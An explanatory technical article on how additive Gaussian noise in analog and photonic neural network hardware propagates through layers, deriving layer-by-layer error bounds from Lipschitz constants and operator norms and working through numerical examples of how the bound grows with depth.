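# How additive Gaussian noise propagates through deep networks: error bounds from Lipschitz constants and operator norms

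## Where does noise arise in an analog neural network, and how is it modelled?

An analog neural network computes with continuous physical quantities, such as the power of a light beam or the strength of an electric current, rather than with digital numbers. Engineers build these networks because analog hardware can do most of a network's arithmetic quickly and with little energy. But physical quantities fluctuate, so every layer adds a little random noise to its signals, and every later layer stretches, shrinks and mixes that noise. The theory of noise propagation describes how far the output can stray from that of the same network without noise, and how that distance grows with the number of layers.

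A layer does two things. It forms weighted sums of its inputs, and it passes each sum through a fixed curve, the activation function. In symbols, layer ℓ turns the vector h_{ℓ−1} into

h_ℓ = φ_ℓ(W_ℓ h_{ℓ−1} + b_ℓ).

The matrix W_ℓ holds the weights, the vector b_ℓ holds constant offsets called biases, and φ_ℓ is the activation function, which acts on each neuron separately. The input is h_0 = x, the number of layers is L, and the width d is the number of neurons in a layer. Convolutional networks, which are common for images, have the same form if we write the image as a single column and arrange the filters into a matrix.

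### How light computes a weighted sum

*Comparative Robustness of Mach–Zehnder and Microring Photonic Matrix Multipliers Under Laser RIN* (Falkenberg, 2026) gives the equations for a typical optical layer. A laser feeds many channels, and the brightness of each channel encodes one input. Each beam then passes through an element that transmits a fraction of the light equal to the weight. All the beams for one neuron fall on the same photodetector, which converts their total power into an electric current. With inputs of 0.5 and 1.0 and weights of 0.8 and 0.3, the detector receives the weighted sum, 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. A transmission cannot be negative, so a signed weight needs separate paths for its positive and negative parts, and the circuit subtracts the negative path's detected power from the positive path's.

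Two optical devices commonly serve as the weight element. A Mach–Zehnder interferometer splits light into two arms and recombines it, and the phase difference between the arms sets how much light comes out. A microring resonator is a tiny loop beside the light path that removes light close to its resonant wavelength. Analog electronic chips instead use adjustable resistors as weights, applying voltages across them and adding the resulting currents on a shared wire.

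Fluctuations in these devices can accumulate as an analog signal passes through the circuit (López-March, Macho-Ortiz et al., 2026, *Noise in analog programmable-photonic computation*). An analog signal can take any value in a range, so if a current that should be 0.700 comes out as 0.703, the circuit cannot detect the error. A digital circuit is immune to most such fluctuations because its signals take only two values, and a gate that receives a slightly wrong voltage still reads it as a 0 or a 1 and outputs a clean signal.

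López-March and colleagues trace the noise in a programmable optical chip from laser to detector. The laser's power and phase fluctuate, as do the phase shifters in the modulator and the computing mesh. The detector adds shot noise, because light arrives in separate photons, and thermal noise, from the random motion of charge. In their system, the laser's power fluctuations, shot noise and thermal noise dominate, while phase noise is negligible.

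*ITO-based Electro-absorption Modulator for Photonic Neural Activation Function* (2019) models the detector's noise with the standard formulas, in which shot noise has standard deviation √(2q(I_s + I_d)Δf) and thermal noise has standard deviation √(4k_BTΔf/R). Here q is the electron's charge, I_s the signal current, I_d the small current that flows without light, Δf the bandwidth, k_B Boltzmann's constant, T the temperature and R the resistance. At 300 kelvin, 50 ohms and a bandwidth of 10 gigahertz, a signal of 1 milliampere has about 1.8 microamperes of each kind of noise, which together come to about 0.26% of the signal. Thermal noise doesn't depend on the signal current, so for a signal of 10 microamperes it is about 18% of the signal. Running faster or at lower power, the two reasons for computing with light, therefore increases the relative noise.

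### The noisy-layer equation

This device-level detail is too fine for studying a whole network. Kosmella, Stabile and Sanders (2023), in *Noise-Resilient Designs for Optical Neural Networks*, treat each component as a black box that performs its task and adds Gaussian noise. They place the noise at three points: modulation (writing a number onto light), weighted addition, and activation.

Where modulation happens depends on the design. In an all-optical network, the signal stays light from the first layer to the last, so modulation noise enters only once, at the input. An optical device then applies the activation and adds its own noise. Li, Yang and colleagues propose such a design in *All-Optical Neural Networks Using Silicon MRR Arrays and III-V SOAs*, with microrings and semiconductor optical amplifiers, chip components that strengthen light with an electric current.

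Most photonic networks instead rely on electronics between the optical layers (Calçado, Turitsyn and Manuylovich, *Small-scale photonic Kolmogorov-Arnold networks using standard telecom nonlinear modules*, 2026). Detectors catch the light after each weighted sum, a computer or circuit applies the activation, and a modulator writes the result back onto light. Applying the activation in software is practically noiseless, but each new modulation adds noise. Some chips skip the digital step. *Integrated photonic deep neural network with end-to-end on-chip backpropagation training* (2025) reports one with optical weights and opto-electronic activations. Converting light into current and back still adds noise in such chips, and *Noise Analysis of Photonic Modulator Neurons* (Ferreira de Lima, Tait and colleagues, 2019) examines the noise of neurons that do this.

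Kosmella and colleagues noticed that the two designs look alike on paper. Both add noise before the activation, from the weighted addition, and again after it, from either the optical activation or the new modulation. One equation covers both:

h̃_ℓ = φ_ℓ(W_ℓ h̃_{ℓ−1} + b_ℓ + n_ℓ) + m_ℓ, with h̃_0 = x + m_0.

The tilde marks a noisy signal. The vector n_ℓ is the noise before the activation, m_ℓ the noise after it, and m_0 the noise on the input. The output deviation e_ℓ = ‖h̃_ℓ − h_ℓ‖ is the distance between the noisy and noiseless outputs of layer ℓ.

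The activation of layer ℓ acts on n_ℓ and may reduce it, whereas m_ℓ is added after that activation and reaches the next one as W_{ℓ+1}m_ℓ. Some studies keep only m_ℓ. *Improving Analog Neural Network Robustness* (Duque, Freire and colleagues, 2024) does so because analog activation circuits are usually more complex than passive connections and more likely to introduce noise. The worked example in the following sections also keeps only m_ℓ. It has 10 layers of 100 neurons, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.01 added to every neuron after each activation.

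The usual model treats n_ℓ and m_ℓ as additive white Gaussian noise. The noise is normally distributed with mean zero, independent across layers and across uses of the network, and its variance does not depend on the signal. Unless stated otherwise, it is also independent across neurons. López-March and colleagues support the Gaussian assumption, since each noise source in their system is Gaussian or close to it. The other assumptions are made more for convenience. Kosmella, Stabile and Sanders (2025), in *In situ fine-tuning of in silico trained Optical Neural Networks*, adopt the model because it predominates in the field, and they leave explicit shot and thermal noise to later work.

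### Other kinds of noise

In *Fundamental aspects of noise in analog-hardware neural networks*, Semenova, Porte and colleagues (2019) measured the noise of an optical network they had built and classified it in two ways. Noise is additive if its size is fixed and multiplicative if it grows in proportion to the signal. It is uncorrelated if it differs from neuron to neuron and correlated if all neurons in a layer receive the same value at the same moment. In the table, y_i is the clean output of neuron i, σ is the noise level, and z or z_i is a standard normal random number.

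| | Separate value for each neuron | One value for the whole layer |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | y_i + σz_i (readout detector, light modulator) | y_i + σz (a shared supply voltage) |
| Multiplicative | y_i(1 + σz_i) (timing jitter in the camera) | y_i(1 + σz) (laser, light modulator) |

In their experiment the light modulator, a programmable screen that shapes the beam, contributed more correlated multiplicative noise than the laser did.

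How the signal-to-noise ratio, the size of the signal divided by the standard deviation of its noise, varies with the signal depends on whether the noise is additive or multiplicative. Semenova and colleagues illustrate this for a single neuron with additive noise of standard deviation 0.014 and multiplicative noise of about 4.5% of the signal. With additive noise alone, the ratio is proportional to the signal, rising from 7 at a signal of 0.1 to 71 at a signal of 1. With multiplicative noise alone, it stays at 22 at every signal level. When both are present, additive noise dominates below a signal of about 0.32 and multiplicative noise dominates above it. Shot noise falls between the two types because its standard deviation grows with the square root of the signal, so a model with constant noise can match it at only one signal level.

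Correlation matters because weighted sums partly average out noise that differs between neurons, but not a fluctuation the neurons share. Falkenberg therefore applies the same fractional fluctuation to all branches fed by one laser, instead of drawing a new one for each weight.

Unlike random noise, fabrication errors are the same on every use. For example, a beam splitter might always send 51% of the light one way instead of the intended 50%. Over repeated runs on one input, random noise scatters the outputs, whereas a fixed error shifts them all together. Averaging more runs doesn't remove this shift, but calibration can. Slow thermal drift stays almost constant during one calculation but changes over many, so a calibration corrects it only for a while.

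### How large the noise is

Shi, Calabretta and Stabile (2022), in *InP photonic integrated multi-layer neural networks*, studied an all-optical network built on indium phosphide, a semiconductor that can both guide and amplify light. Amplifiers set the weights, and another amplifier supplies the activation. A strong input beam uses up that amplifier's gain, which changes the strength of a second beam of another colour. According to Kosmella and colleagues, Shi and colleagues estimated the noise by training a two-layer network on a computer to recognise handwritten digits, transferring the weights to the optical hardware, and then raising the noise in the computer model until its accuracy fell to that of the hardware. The match required a noise standard deviation of 8 to 10% of the signal range for weighted addition and 10 to 15% for activation.

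These noise levels are large. For a sigmoid activation, whose outputs run from 0 to 1, the activation noise would have a standard deviation of 0.10 to 0.15, ten to fifteen times the 0.01 in the worked example. They are also indirect estimates, because the fit matched accuracy rather than the fluctuations of individual signals. The noise terms therefore include the effects of every other hardware imperfection, even fixed errors that are not noise. Good components can be much less noisy. Calçado and colleagues put the relative noise of their commercial amplifiers at about 0.1 to 0.3%, compared with roughly 4% in their robustness tests. The range for optical hardware therefore spans two orders of magnitude, and any prediction for a particular device needs that device's own noise level.

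### Where the Gaussian model fails

Additive Gaussian noise is a reasonable model only when each signal contains many photons. A beam that delivers 10,000 photons on average has a standard deviation of 100, or 1%, and a Gaussian fits the counts well. With 4 photons on average, the standard deviation is 2, and the Gaussian assigns a probability of about 2% to a negative count. *Training single-electron and single-photon stochastic physical neural networks* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which a neuron outputs 0 or 1 at random and its input sets only the probability, so the noise can no longer be modelled as a small disturbance added to a definite value.

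Limited signal ranges cause a milder failure of the Gaussian model. Detectors and amplifiers saturate at high signal levels. Optical power cannot drop below zero, so Calçado and colleagues clamp their noisy signals at zero. Clamping makes the noise asymmetric. A neuron whose clean output is zero, for example, then has an average output of 0.4 standard deviations of the original noise. But clamping never moves a noisy value further from a clean value within the range, so an upper bound on the deviation still holds even though the noise is no longer Gaussian.

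Errors in the weights are harder to model. If the hardware realises W_ℓ + ΔW instead of W_ℓ, the layer receives an extra term ΔW h̃_{ℓ−1}, which depends on the signal and is zero when the signal is zero. In Falkenberg's drift model, one random factor multiplies all the weights that feed a given output and so scales the whole sum. In microring hardware, heat from one ring also shifts the resonance of its neighbours. *Opto-ViT-v2* (2026) models this crosstalk explicitly, on the grounds that the error depends on the programmed weights and independent Gaussian noise cannot reproduce it.

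### Norms, gains and Lipschitz constants

Calculating how much a layer can enlarge a deviation requires a measure of length for vectors and a measure of stretching for matrices and activations. The Euclidean norm of a vector v, written ‖v‖, is its length. For example, (0.3, 0.4) has norm √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5.

A matrix can stretch some directions more than others. For example, the matrix W with rows (0.6, 0) and (0.8, 1) turns (1, 1) into (0.6, 1.8), which is about 1.34 times as long, and (1, −1) into (0.6, −0.2), which is only about 0.45 times as long. These are the largest and smallest factors by which W changes a vector's length. They are called the singular values of W, and they are also the half-axes of the ellipse onto which W maps the unit circle. The operator norm ‖W‖ is the largest singular value, here about 1.34, so ‖Wv‖ ≤ ‖W‖‖v‖ for every v.

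The Frobenius norm ‖W‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which here is √(0.36 + 0 + 0.64 + 1) = 1.41. It also equals the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, √(1.8 + 0.2), so it is never smaller than the operator norm. Both norms are submultiplicative, which means the norm of a product of matrices is at most the product of their norms. Applying W twice stretches a vector by a factor of at most 1.65, while the product of the operator norms is 1.34² = 1.80. The actual factor is smaller because the first application turns the vector it stretches most away from the direction that W stretches most.

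The corresponding quantity for an activation is its Lipschitz constant a_ℓ, the largest factor by which the function can stretch the distance between two inputs. For a smooth curve, this is the steepest slope. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged, has constant 1. The S-shaped curve tanh, which runs from −1 to 1, also has constant 1, and the sigmoid 1/(1 + e^{−u}) has constant 1/4. For example, the points (0, 0) and (0.3, 0.4) are 0.5 apart. Applied to each coordinate, ReLU leaves that distance at 0.5, tanh reduces it to 0.479, and the sigmoid reduces it to 0.124, just under the bound of 0.5/4 = 0.125.

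Layer ℓ multiplies the size of an incoming deviation by at most g_ℓ = a_ℓ‖W_ℓ‖, its worst-case gain. For the matrix above, this gain is 1.34 with tanh and 0.34 with the sigmoid.

Independent Gaussian noise rarely points in the direction that a layer stretches most. A Gaussian vector with d independent components of standard deviation σ is equally likely to point in any direction, and its mean squared length is dσ². With σ = 0.01, its root-mean-square length is 0.014 in two dimensions and 0.1 in the 100 dimensions of the worked example. The mean-square gain is the average factor by which a layer multiplies the variance of such noise. For a linear layer with d inputs it is ‖W‖_F²/d, which is 2/2 = 1 for the matrix above. On average, W therefore leaves the mean squared length of the noise unchanged, although it can stretch a single vector by a third. This average does not apply to correlated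 noise, which has the form (z, z) and always lies along (1, 1), the direction that W stretches most. W increases the root-mean-square length of this noise from 0.014 to 0.019. A matrix whose rows each sum to zero would cancel it completely.

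## How is the layer-by-layer error bound derived?

The derivation compares a noisy and a noiseless network that have the same weights and receive the same input. Their outputs at layer ℓ differ because the weights and the activation stretch or shrink the deviation from layer ℓ−1, and because layer ℓ adds its own noise. The derivation bounds both contributions using only the definitions of the Lipschitz constant and the operator norm, and the triangle inequality (the length of a sum of vectors is at most the sum of their lengths).

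### One layer

Write u_ℓ = W_ℓh_{ℓ−1} + b_ℓ for the noiseless weighted sum and ũ_ℓ = W_ℓh̃_{ℓ−1} + b_ℓ + n_ℓ for the noisy one. The output deviation then satisfies:

| Line | Reason |
|---|---|
| e_ℓ = ‖φ_ℓ(ũ_ℓ) + m_ℓ − φ_ℓ(u_ℓ)‖ | definition of the output deviation |
| ≤ ‖φ_ℓ(ũ_ℓ) − φ_ℓ(u_ℓ)‖ + ‖m_ℓ‖ | triangle inequality |
| ≤ a_ℓ‖ũ_ℓ − u_ℓ‖ + ‖m_ℓ‖ | Lipschitz constant of the activation |
| = a_ℓ‖W_ℓ(h̃_{ℓ−1} − h_{ℓ−1}) + n_ℓ‖ + ‖m_ℓ‖ | the bias cancels |
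| ≤ a_ℓ(‖W_ℓ(h̃_{ℓ−1} − h_{ℓ−1})‖ + ‖n_ℓ‖) + ‖m_ℓ‖ | triangle inequality |
| ≤ a_ℓ(‖W_ℓ‖ e_{ℓ−1} + ‖n_ℓ‖) + ‖m_ℓ‖ | operator norm of the weights |

The last line is the recursion. Suppose a deviation of length 0.1 reaches a layer whose weight matrix has operator norm 1.34, and the layer adds noise of length 0.02 before the activation and 0.01 after it. With tanh, the new deviation is at most 0.134 + 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.164. With the sigmoid, it is at most (0.134 + 0.02)/4 + 0.01 = 0.049.

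The last step also works with the Frobenius norm, but the bound is usually much weaker. For example, a 100 × 100 rotation matrix has operator norm 1 and Frobenius norm 10.

Kosmella and colleagues treat the noise after an activation as the pre-activation noise of an extra layer whose weight matrix and activation function are both the identity. This layer has gain 1, so they get the same result without a separate term for m_ℓ.

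### All layers

The recursion starts at the input, where e_0 = ‖m_0‖. To shorten the formulas, let r_ℓ = a_ℓ‖n_ℓ‖ + ‖m_ℓ‖ stand for the fresh noise of layer ℓ, measured at that layer's output, and let r_0 = ‖m_0‖. With the worst-case gain g_ℓ = a_ℓ‖W_ℓ‖, the recursion becomes e_ℓ ≤ g_ℓe_{ℓ−1} + r_ℓ. Substituting it into itself for three layers gives

e_3 ≤ g_3g_2g_1r_0 + g_3g_2r_1 + g_3r_2 + r_3,

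and for L layers

e_L ≤ Σ_{k=0}^{L} (g_{k+1}g_{k+2}⋯g_L) r_k,

where the empty product for k = L equals 1. Each layer's noise is multiplied by the worst-case gains of all later layers. In the worked example, where only m_ℓ is present, every layer adds a noise vector of typical length 0.1. If all the gains were exactly 1, the bound would simply be the sum of ten such lengths, about 1.0. Other gains make it grow or level off with depth.

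We can also interpret the sum by treating layers k+1 to L as a separate network whose input contains the noise of layer k. The product of gains is an upper bound on this smaller network's Lipschitz constant, so the error bound stays valid if we replace the product with the true constant or a tighter upper bound on it. Computing the constant exactly is NP-hard even for fully connected and convolutional networks, as Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) note in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, whereas the product needs only one norm per layer.

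### Why the biases and the input drop out

Both networks add the same bias, so it cancels when we subtract one from the other. The bias still affects the actual deviation because it determines where on the activation curve a neuron operates. For example, a ReLU neuron with a strongly negative bias outputs zero with or without a little noise. The bound doesn't reflect this effect because it uses a_ℓ, the steepest slope anywhere on the curve.

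The input x drops out of the bound for a similar reason. The initial difference between x + m_0 and x is m_0 for every x. The recursion then uses only a_ℓ and ‖W_ℓ‖, which are the largest stretching factors over all possible signals. For any given set of noise vectors, one calculation therefore bounds the deviation for every input. Kosmella and colleagues use this to give a guarantee that covers all inputs simultaneously.

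The derivation doesn't use probability, so it also holds for correlated noise, for a constant offset and for noise that clamping has made asymmetric. Gaussian statistics are needed only to estimate how long the noise vectors are likely to be.

The input does come back if the noise depends on the signal. When a fluctuating laser scales a whole layer's output by 1 + σz, the noise vector's length is σ|z| times the length of that output, which depends on x. Errors in the weights have the same effect. If the hardware applies W_ℓ + ΔW, the recursion becomes

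e_ℓ ≤ a_ℓ(‖W_ℓ + ΔW‖ e_{ℓ−1} + ‖ΔW h_{ℓ−1}‖ + ‖n_ℓ‖) + ‖m_ℓ‖,

and the new term contains the noiseless signal h_{ℓ−1}. A bound for all inputs then needs a limit on the size of the signals, such as the range that the hardware can represent.

### A two-layer example

Take a network of two ReLU layers without biases. The first weight matrix, W_1 = diag(2, 0.5), doubles the first coordinate and halves the second. The second matrix, W_2 = diag(0.5, 2), halves the first coordinate and doubles the second. The input is (1, 1), and the only noise is m_0 = (0.1, 0.1). Both matrices have operator norm 2 and ReLU has Lipschitz constant 1, so each layer's worst-case gain is 2.

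| | Noiseless signal | Noisy signal | True deviation | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | (1, 1) | (1.1, 1.1) | 0.141 | 0.141 |
| After layer 1 | (2, 0.5) | (2.2, 0.55) | 0.206 | 0.283 |
| After layer 2 | (1, 1) | (1.1, 1.1) | 0.141 | 0.566 |

The bound is four times the true deviation because it is computed as if both layers doubled the same vector. Here, each layer halves the coordinate that the other doubles. For the input (−1, 1), ReLU sets the first coordinate to zero with or without the noise, so the true deviation falls to 0.1 while the bound stays at 0.566.

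The bound can also be exact. If the only noise is m_1 = (0, 0.1), added after the first layer, the second layer doubles it to (0, 0.2). The true deviation and the bound are both 0.2.

### Which layers the recursion covers

The recursion applies to any layer with a finite worst-case gain. According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), that includes all the standard layers of feed-forward networks except attention.

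Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) list the constants of further activations in their review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*. Softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, has constant 1. GELU, a smooth curve common in language models, has a constant of about 1.13, so it can slightly enlarge a deviation. Softmax, which turns a list of scores into probabilities, has constant 1/2. Luo and colleagues also correct earlier papers that gave 1 as the constant for softmax and the sigmoid. The bound is still valid with 1, but over ten sigmoid layers it makes the bound on the effect of input noise 4^10, or about a million, times larger than necessary.

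A convolution slides the same small set of weights, the kernel, across an image. It is a linear operation, so its gain is the operator norm of the corresponding matrix. The Fourier transform gives this norm without requiring the full matrix, which is huge. A convolution with one input and one output image multiplies each spatial frequency by its own factor, and the operator norm is the largest of these factors in absolute value. In one dimension, the blurring kernel (1/4, 1/2, 1/4) leaves a constant signal unchanged and removes one that alternates between 1 and −1 from pixel to pixel, so its gain is 1. The kernel (−1, 2, −1) removes the constant signal and multiplies the alternating one by 4, so its gain is 4.

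With C input images and D output images, each frequency has a D × C matrix instead of a single factor. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) takes the operator norm of this matrix at each frequency and then the maximum over frequencies. It also treats convolutions that skip positions, for which several frequencies share one larger matrix. Zou, Balan and Singh (2018) use the same maximum in *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks*, but they state it as a squared gain, so the square root of their figure is comparable to g_ℓ. The result is exact for an image that wraps around at its edges. If the network pads the image with zeros instead, the maximum over all frequencies is still an upper bound.

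Average pooling replaces each block of k values with its mean. Adding k values multiplies the squared length of a deviation by at most k, and dividing the sum by k then divides the squared length by k², so the gain is 1/√k, or 1/2 for the usual 2 × 2 blocks. Max pooling keeps the largest value of each block and has gain at most 1 if the blocks don't overlap. If they do, one input value can set several outputs, so the gain can exceed 1.

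A residual connection adds a block's input to its output, so that h becomes h + F(h). By the triangle inequality, the gain of this residual block is at most 1 + g, where g is the gain of F. The bound therefore never shrinks across a residual block, although the deviation can. If F(h) = −h/2, the block halves every deviation, but the bound grows by a factor of 1.5. For networks with arbitrary skip connections, Luo and colleagues prove that the total gain is at most the sum, over all paths from input to output, of the product of the gains along each path. Two residual blocks in a row have four paths, with a total of 1 + g_1 + g_2 + g_1g_2, which equals (1 + g_1)(1 + g_2). Ten blocks have 1,024 paths, so multiplying block by block is more practical.

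Normalisation layers rescale the signal to a standard size. Batch normalisation uses fixed factors after training, so it is a linear layer whose gain is its largest factor. Layer normalisation divides each vector by the standard deviation of its entries, which can be close to zero, so designers add a small constant ε to the variance. In *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability*, Emadi (2026) bounds the gain by max|γ|/√ε, where γ are the learned scale factors. With γ = 1 and the common choice ε = 10⁻⁵, the bound is about 316. The gain is only about 1 for a vector whose entries have a standard deviation of 1, but the recursion has to allow for nearly constant vectors, where the layer would magnify small noise.

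### Attention needs bounded inputs

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, process a sequence of vectors called tokens. In dot-product self-attention, each output is a weighted average over all tokens. The weights come from a softmax of dot products between tokens, so they also depend on the input. Kim and colleagues proved that this operation has no finite Lipschitz constant.

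The argument is easiest to follow when each token is a single number and token i weights token j in proportion to e^{x_i x_j}. If x_i = 0, all weights are equal and the output is the mean of the tokens. A small change in x_i shifts the weights towards the larger or the smaller tokens, and the average moves more when the tokens are further apart. With tokens 0 and 10, noise of 0.01 on the first token moves its output from 5.00 to 5.25, amplifying the noise about 25 times. With tokens 0 and 100, the same noise moves the output from 50 to 73, an amplification of about 2,300 times. The variance of the tokens determines the amplification, which has no upper limit.

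If the inputs stay within a fixed range, the gain is finite. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) notes that every existing upper bound for dot-product attention makes this assumption, and treats it as harmless because real input spaces are finite. Kim and colleagues are more cautious. Even with bounded inputs, the gain depends on the range and may be enormous, and the range at each layer depends on the weights of earlier layers. Gaussian noise is also unbounded, so a noisy signal stays within a given range only with some probability, unless the hardware saturates or the network limits the signal.

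Many transformers limit the size of attention's input by placing layer normalisation directly before attention. Emadi shows that the root-mean-square size of each normalised token is at most max|γ| + max|β|, where the β are learned offsets, however large the signal was before normalisation. This limit does not cover noise that the hardware adds between the normalisation and the attention, so an analog design would still need a saturating component there.

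The resulting bounds are large. A bound by Castin and colleagues, which Luo and colleagues reproduce, grows with the square of the token vectors' maximum length and with the square root of the number of tokens. For 100 tokens of length up to 10, with weight matrices of norm 1, it is about 3,500. Emadi's bound for attention doesn't grow with the number of tokens, because it measures the largest deviation of any one token instead of the deviation of the whole sequence. Converting it to the Euclidean norm used here can multiply it by up to the square root of the sequence length.

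For one attention head of width 64, with all weight norms and γ equal to 1 and β equal to 0, Emadi's formula gives a gain of 17. A complete transformer layer also has two layer normalisations, two residual connections and a small feed-forward network. If that network has gain 1 and ε is 10⁻⁵, the bound for the whole layer is about (1 + 316 × 17)(1 + 316), or 1.7 million. The recursion therefore covers transformers of this type, but a bound this large for a single layer is useless to a hardware designer.

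Kim and colleagues propose changing the attention instead. Their version computes the weights from distances between tokens rather than dot products, and is Lipschitz for all inputs if two of its weight matrices are equal. Its Lipschitz bound in the Euclidean norm still grows slightly faster than the square root of the number of tokens. The change did little harm to accuracy in their test of predicting the next character in English text. With a fixed learning rate, the best loss was 1.008 with the new attention and 1.017 with the standard one, where lower is better.

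### Where the argument comes from

Rudolf Lipschitz stated his condition in 1864 in a study of Fourier series, as Brau and colleagues recount. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues applied it to deep networks to explain their discovery that tiny, deliberately chosen changes to an image can make a network misclassify it. They call such images adversarial examples. They showed that the bias cancels and that a perturbation r of the input changes the output by at most ‖r‖ times the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants. This bound is the first term of the unrolled sum, with m_0 = r and no other noise.

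Szegedy and colleagues computed an upper bound on the gain of each layer in AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. The bounds are 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for the five convolutional layers, and 3.12, 4 and 4 for the three fully connected layers. The product of these eight bounds is about 790,000, even without the normalisation layers in between. Szegedy and colleagues point out that a small product would rule out adversarial examples, but a large one doesn't prove that they exist.

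The argument was therefore meant for perturbations chosen to do the most harm, and random noise does much less harm. On handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, chosen perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 made a network misclassify every image. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits barely readable, yet about half of them were still classified correctly.

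Couellan (2019) applied the argument to random input noise of limited size in *The coupling effect of Lipschitz regularization in deep neural networks*. One network in the paper has ReLU activations and weight matrices with operator norms of 2.83, 1.95 and 1.83, so input noise of length 0.1 can grow to at most about 1.0. Couellan's formula contains only this input-noise term because the layers themselves are noiseless. If each of the three layers also added noise of length 0.1 to its output, the unrolled sum would be about 1.65.

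In analog hardware, the layers do add errors. In *CorrectNet*, Eldebiky, Zhang and colleagues (2022) considered chips that use resistors as weights, where each weight is multiplied by a random factor. They bounded how much a layer can amplify an error from earlier layers by the operator norm of its disturbed weight matrix. Since this norm is random, they replaced every factor with its mean plus three standard deviations. This gives only an approximate bound, because shrinking an entry can raise the norm. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) has operator norm 1.41, but the norm rises to 1.62 if the last entry shrinks to almost zero. Their inequality also omits the new error ΔW h_{ℓ−1} that each layer contributes.

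Kosmella and colleagues derived the full recursion in 2023, with fresh additive noise at the input and in every layer. Their network runs several noisy copies of each layer in parallel, and the next layer averages the results. Their formula therefore sums over all copies, and with one copy per layer it reduces to the unrolled bound above. They then used the Gaussian distribution of the noise to calculate how many copies are enough to keep the deviation small with high probability.

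## How fast does the bound grow with depth when the noise is Gaussian?

The unrolled sum bounds the output deviation in terms of the lengths of the noise vectors. Gaussian noise has no maximum length, so no fixed number limits the deviation with certainty. The bound can instead limit either the average deviation or the level that the deviation exceeds with some small probability, such as 1%. Both versions require the distribution of the length of a Gaussian vector.

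### The length of a Gaussian vector

A vector of d independent Gaussian components with standard deviation σ has the mean length

σ√2 Γ((d+1)/2)/Γ(d/2),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. Kosmella and colleagues use this formula in their proof. The mean is 0.80σ for one component, 1.25σ for two and 9.975σ for a hundred. It is always slightly below the root-mean-square length σ√d, and the gap shrinks as d grows. For the worked example the mean is 0.09975, so the rest of this section uses the root-mean-square length, 0.1.

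The length of the noise vector also varies little. In the worked example, 95% of noise vectors have lengths between 0.086 and 0.114. With 10,000 neurons, the typical length rises to 1.0, but the 95% range is only 0.986 to 1.014. Vershynin (2025), in *High-Dimensional Probability*, explains why the spread stays the same while the length grows. For σ = 1, the squared length is a sum of d independent terms, so it has mean d and varies by an amount proportional to √d. Taking the square root turns this into a roughly constant variation around √d. Gaussian vectors therefore lie in a thin shell around a sphere. Their density is highest at the origin, but few fall there because a high-dimensional ball has almost no volume near its centre.

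An inequality for Lipschitz functions turns this into a usable limit. If F has Lipschitz constant K and its input is a vector of independent standard normal numbers, then F exceeds its mean by s or more with probability at most exp(−s²/(2K²)). *A Friendly Tutorial on Mean-Field Spin Glass Techniques for Non-Physicists* (2022) states it in this form. The length of σ times such a vector is a Lipschitz function with K = σ, and its mean is below σ√d. Setting s = σt gives

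P(‖m_ℓ‖ ≥ σ(√d + t)) ≤ exp(−t²/2).

In the worked example, the norm of a layer's noise therefore exceeds 0.13 with probability at most 1.1%. The true probability is about 0.002%, so the inequality is conservative.

The inequality requires independent noise in each neuron. If all 100 neurons receive the same random value σz, the noise vector has length 0.1|z|. Its root-mean-square length is still 0.1, but the length varies much more. One in a thousand of these vectors is longer than 0.33, compared with 0.122 for independent noise.

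### All ten layers at once

The bound on the output deviation requires all ten noise vectors to be short in the same run. By the union bound, the probability that at least one is too long is at most the sum of the ten individual probabilities, so a failure probability of 0.1% per layer gives at least 99% confidence for all ten. Solving exp(−t²/2) = 0.001 gives t = 3.72, so with at least 99% probability every layer's noise is shorter than 0.01 × (10 + 3.72) = 0.137.

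Kosmella and colleagues multiply the layers' success probabilities rather than using the union bound, which is valid because the noise is independent across layers. This changes the limit of 0.137 by only about 0.00001, and the union bound also holds if the layers' noise is dependent. Their inequality for the length of the noise differs more from the one above, because it contains unspecified constants and a measure of spread that grows with the square root of the width. This measure is about 12 for 100 neurons, while the corresponding value in the inequality above is 1 at every width. Their inequality is enough to prove that some finite number of hardware copies suffices, but not to calculate that number for a particular network.

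### Three kinds of growth

Suppose every layer has the same worst-case gain g and adds noise of length r. The unrolled sum is then a geometric series:

e_L ≤ r(1 + g + g² + ⋯ + g^{L−1}) = r(g^L − 1)/(g − 1),

or simply rL if g = 1. With r = 0.1, the bound on the output deviation is:

| Layers | g = 0.9 | g = 1 | g = 1.5 | g = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 1.0 | 11.3 | 102 |
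| 20 | 0.88 | 2.0 | 665 | 105,000 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 5.0 | 1.3 × 10⁸ | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ |

When g < 1, the bound levels off at r/(1 − g), which is 1.0 for g = 0.9, because at that point each layer shrinks the existing noise by as much as it adds. The bound grows linearly with depth at g = 1 and exponentially when g > 1, where the early layers contribute most. At g = 2, the first layer's noise accounts for 51 of the bound's total of 102.

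These values bound the average deviation. A bound that holds with 99% probability uses 0.137 instead of 0.1, which gives 0.89, 1.37, 15.5 and 140 for ten layers.

The benefit of reducing component noise depends on g. If the bound must stay at a fixed level, halving the noise doubles the permitted depth when g = 1, but adds only about one layer when g = 2, because each layer then doubles the bound.

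For some networks, the larger values in the table carry no information. Tanh outputs lie between −1 and 1, so two noiseless vectors of 100 tanh outputs are at most 20 apart at any depth. Noise after the last activation adds about 0.1. At g = 2 the bound passes 20 at the eighth layer and keeps growing, although the deviation stays below about 20.1.

When the gains differ between layers, the bound depends on their order as well as their product. For example, a network might have five layers with gain 2 and five with gain 0.5, each adding noise of length 0.1. If the amplifying layers come first, the bound at the output is 0.29, because the later layers shrink the accumulated noise. If the amplifying layers come last, the bound is 9.3.

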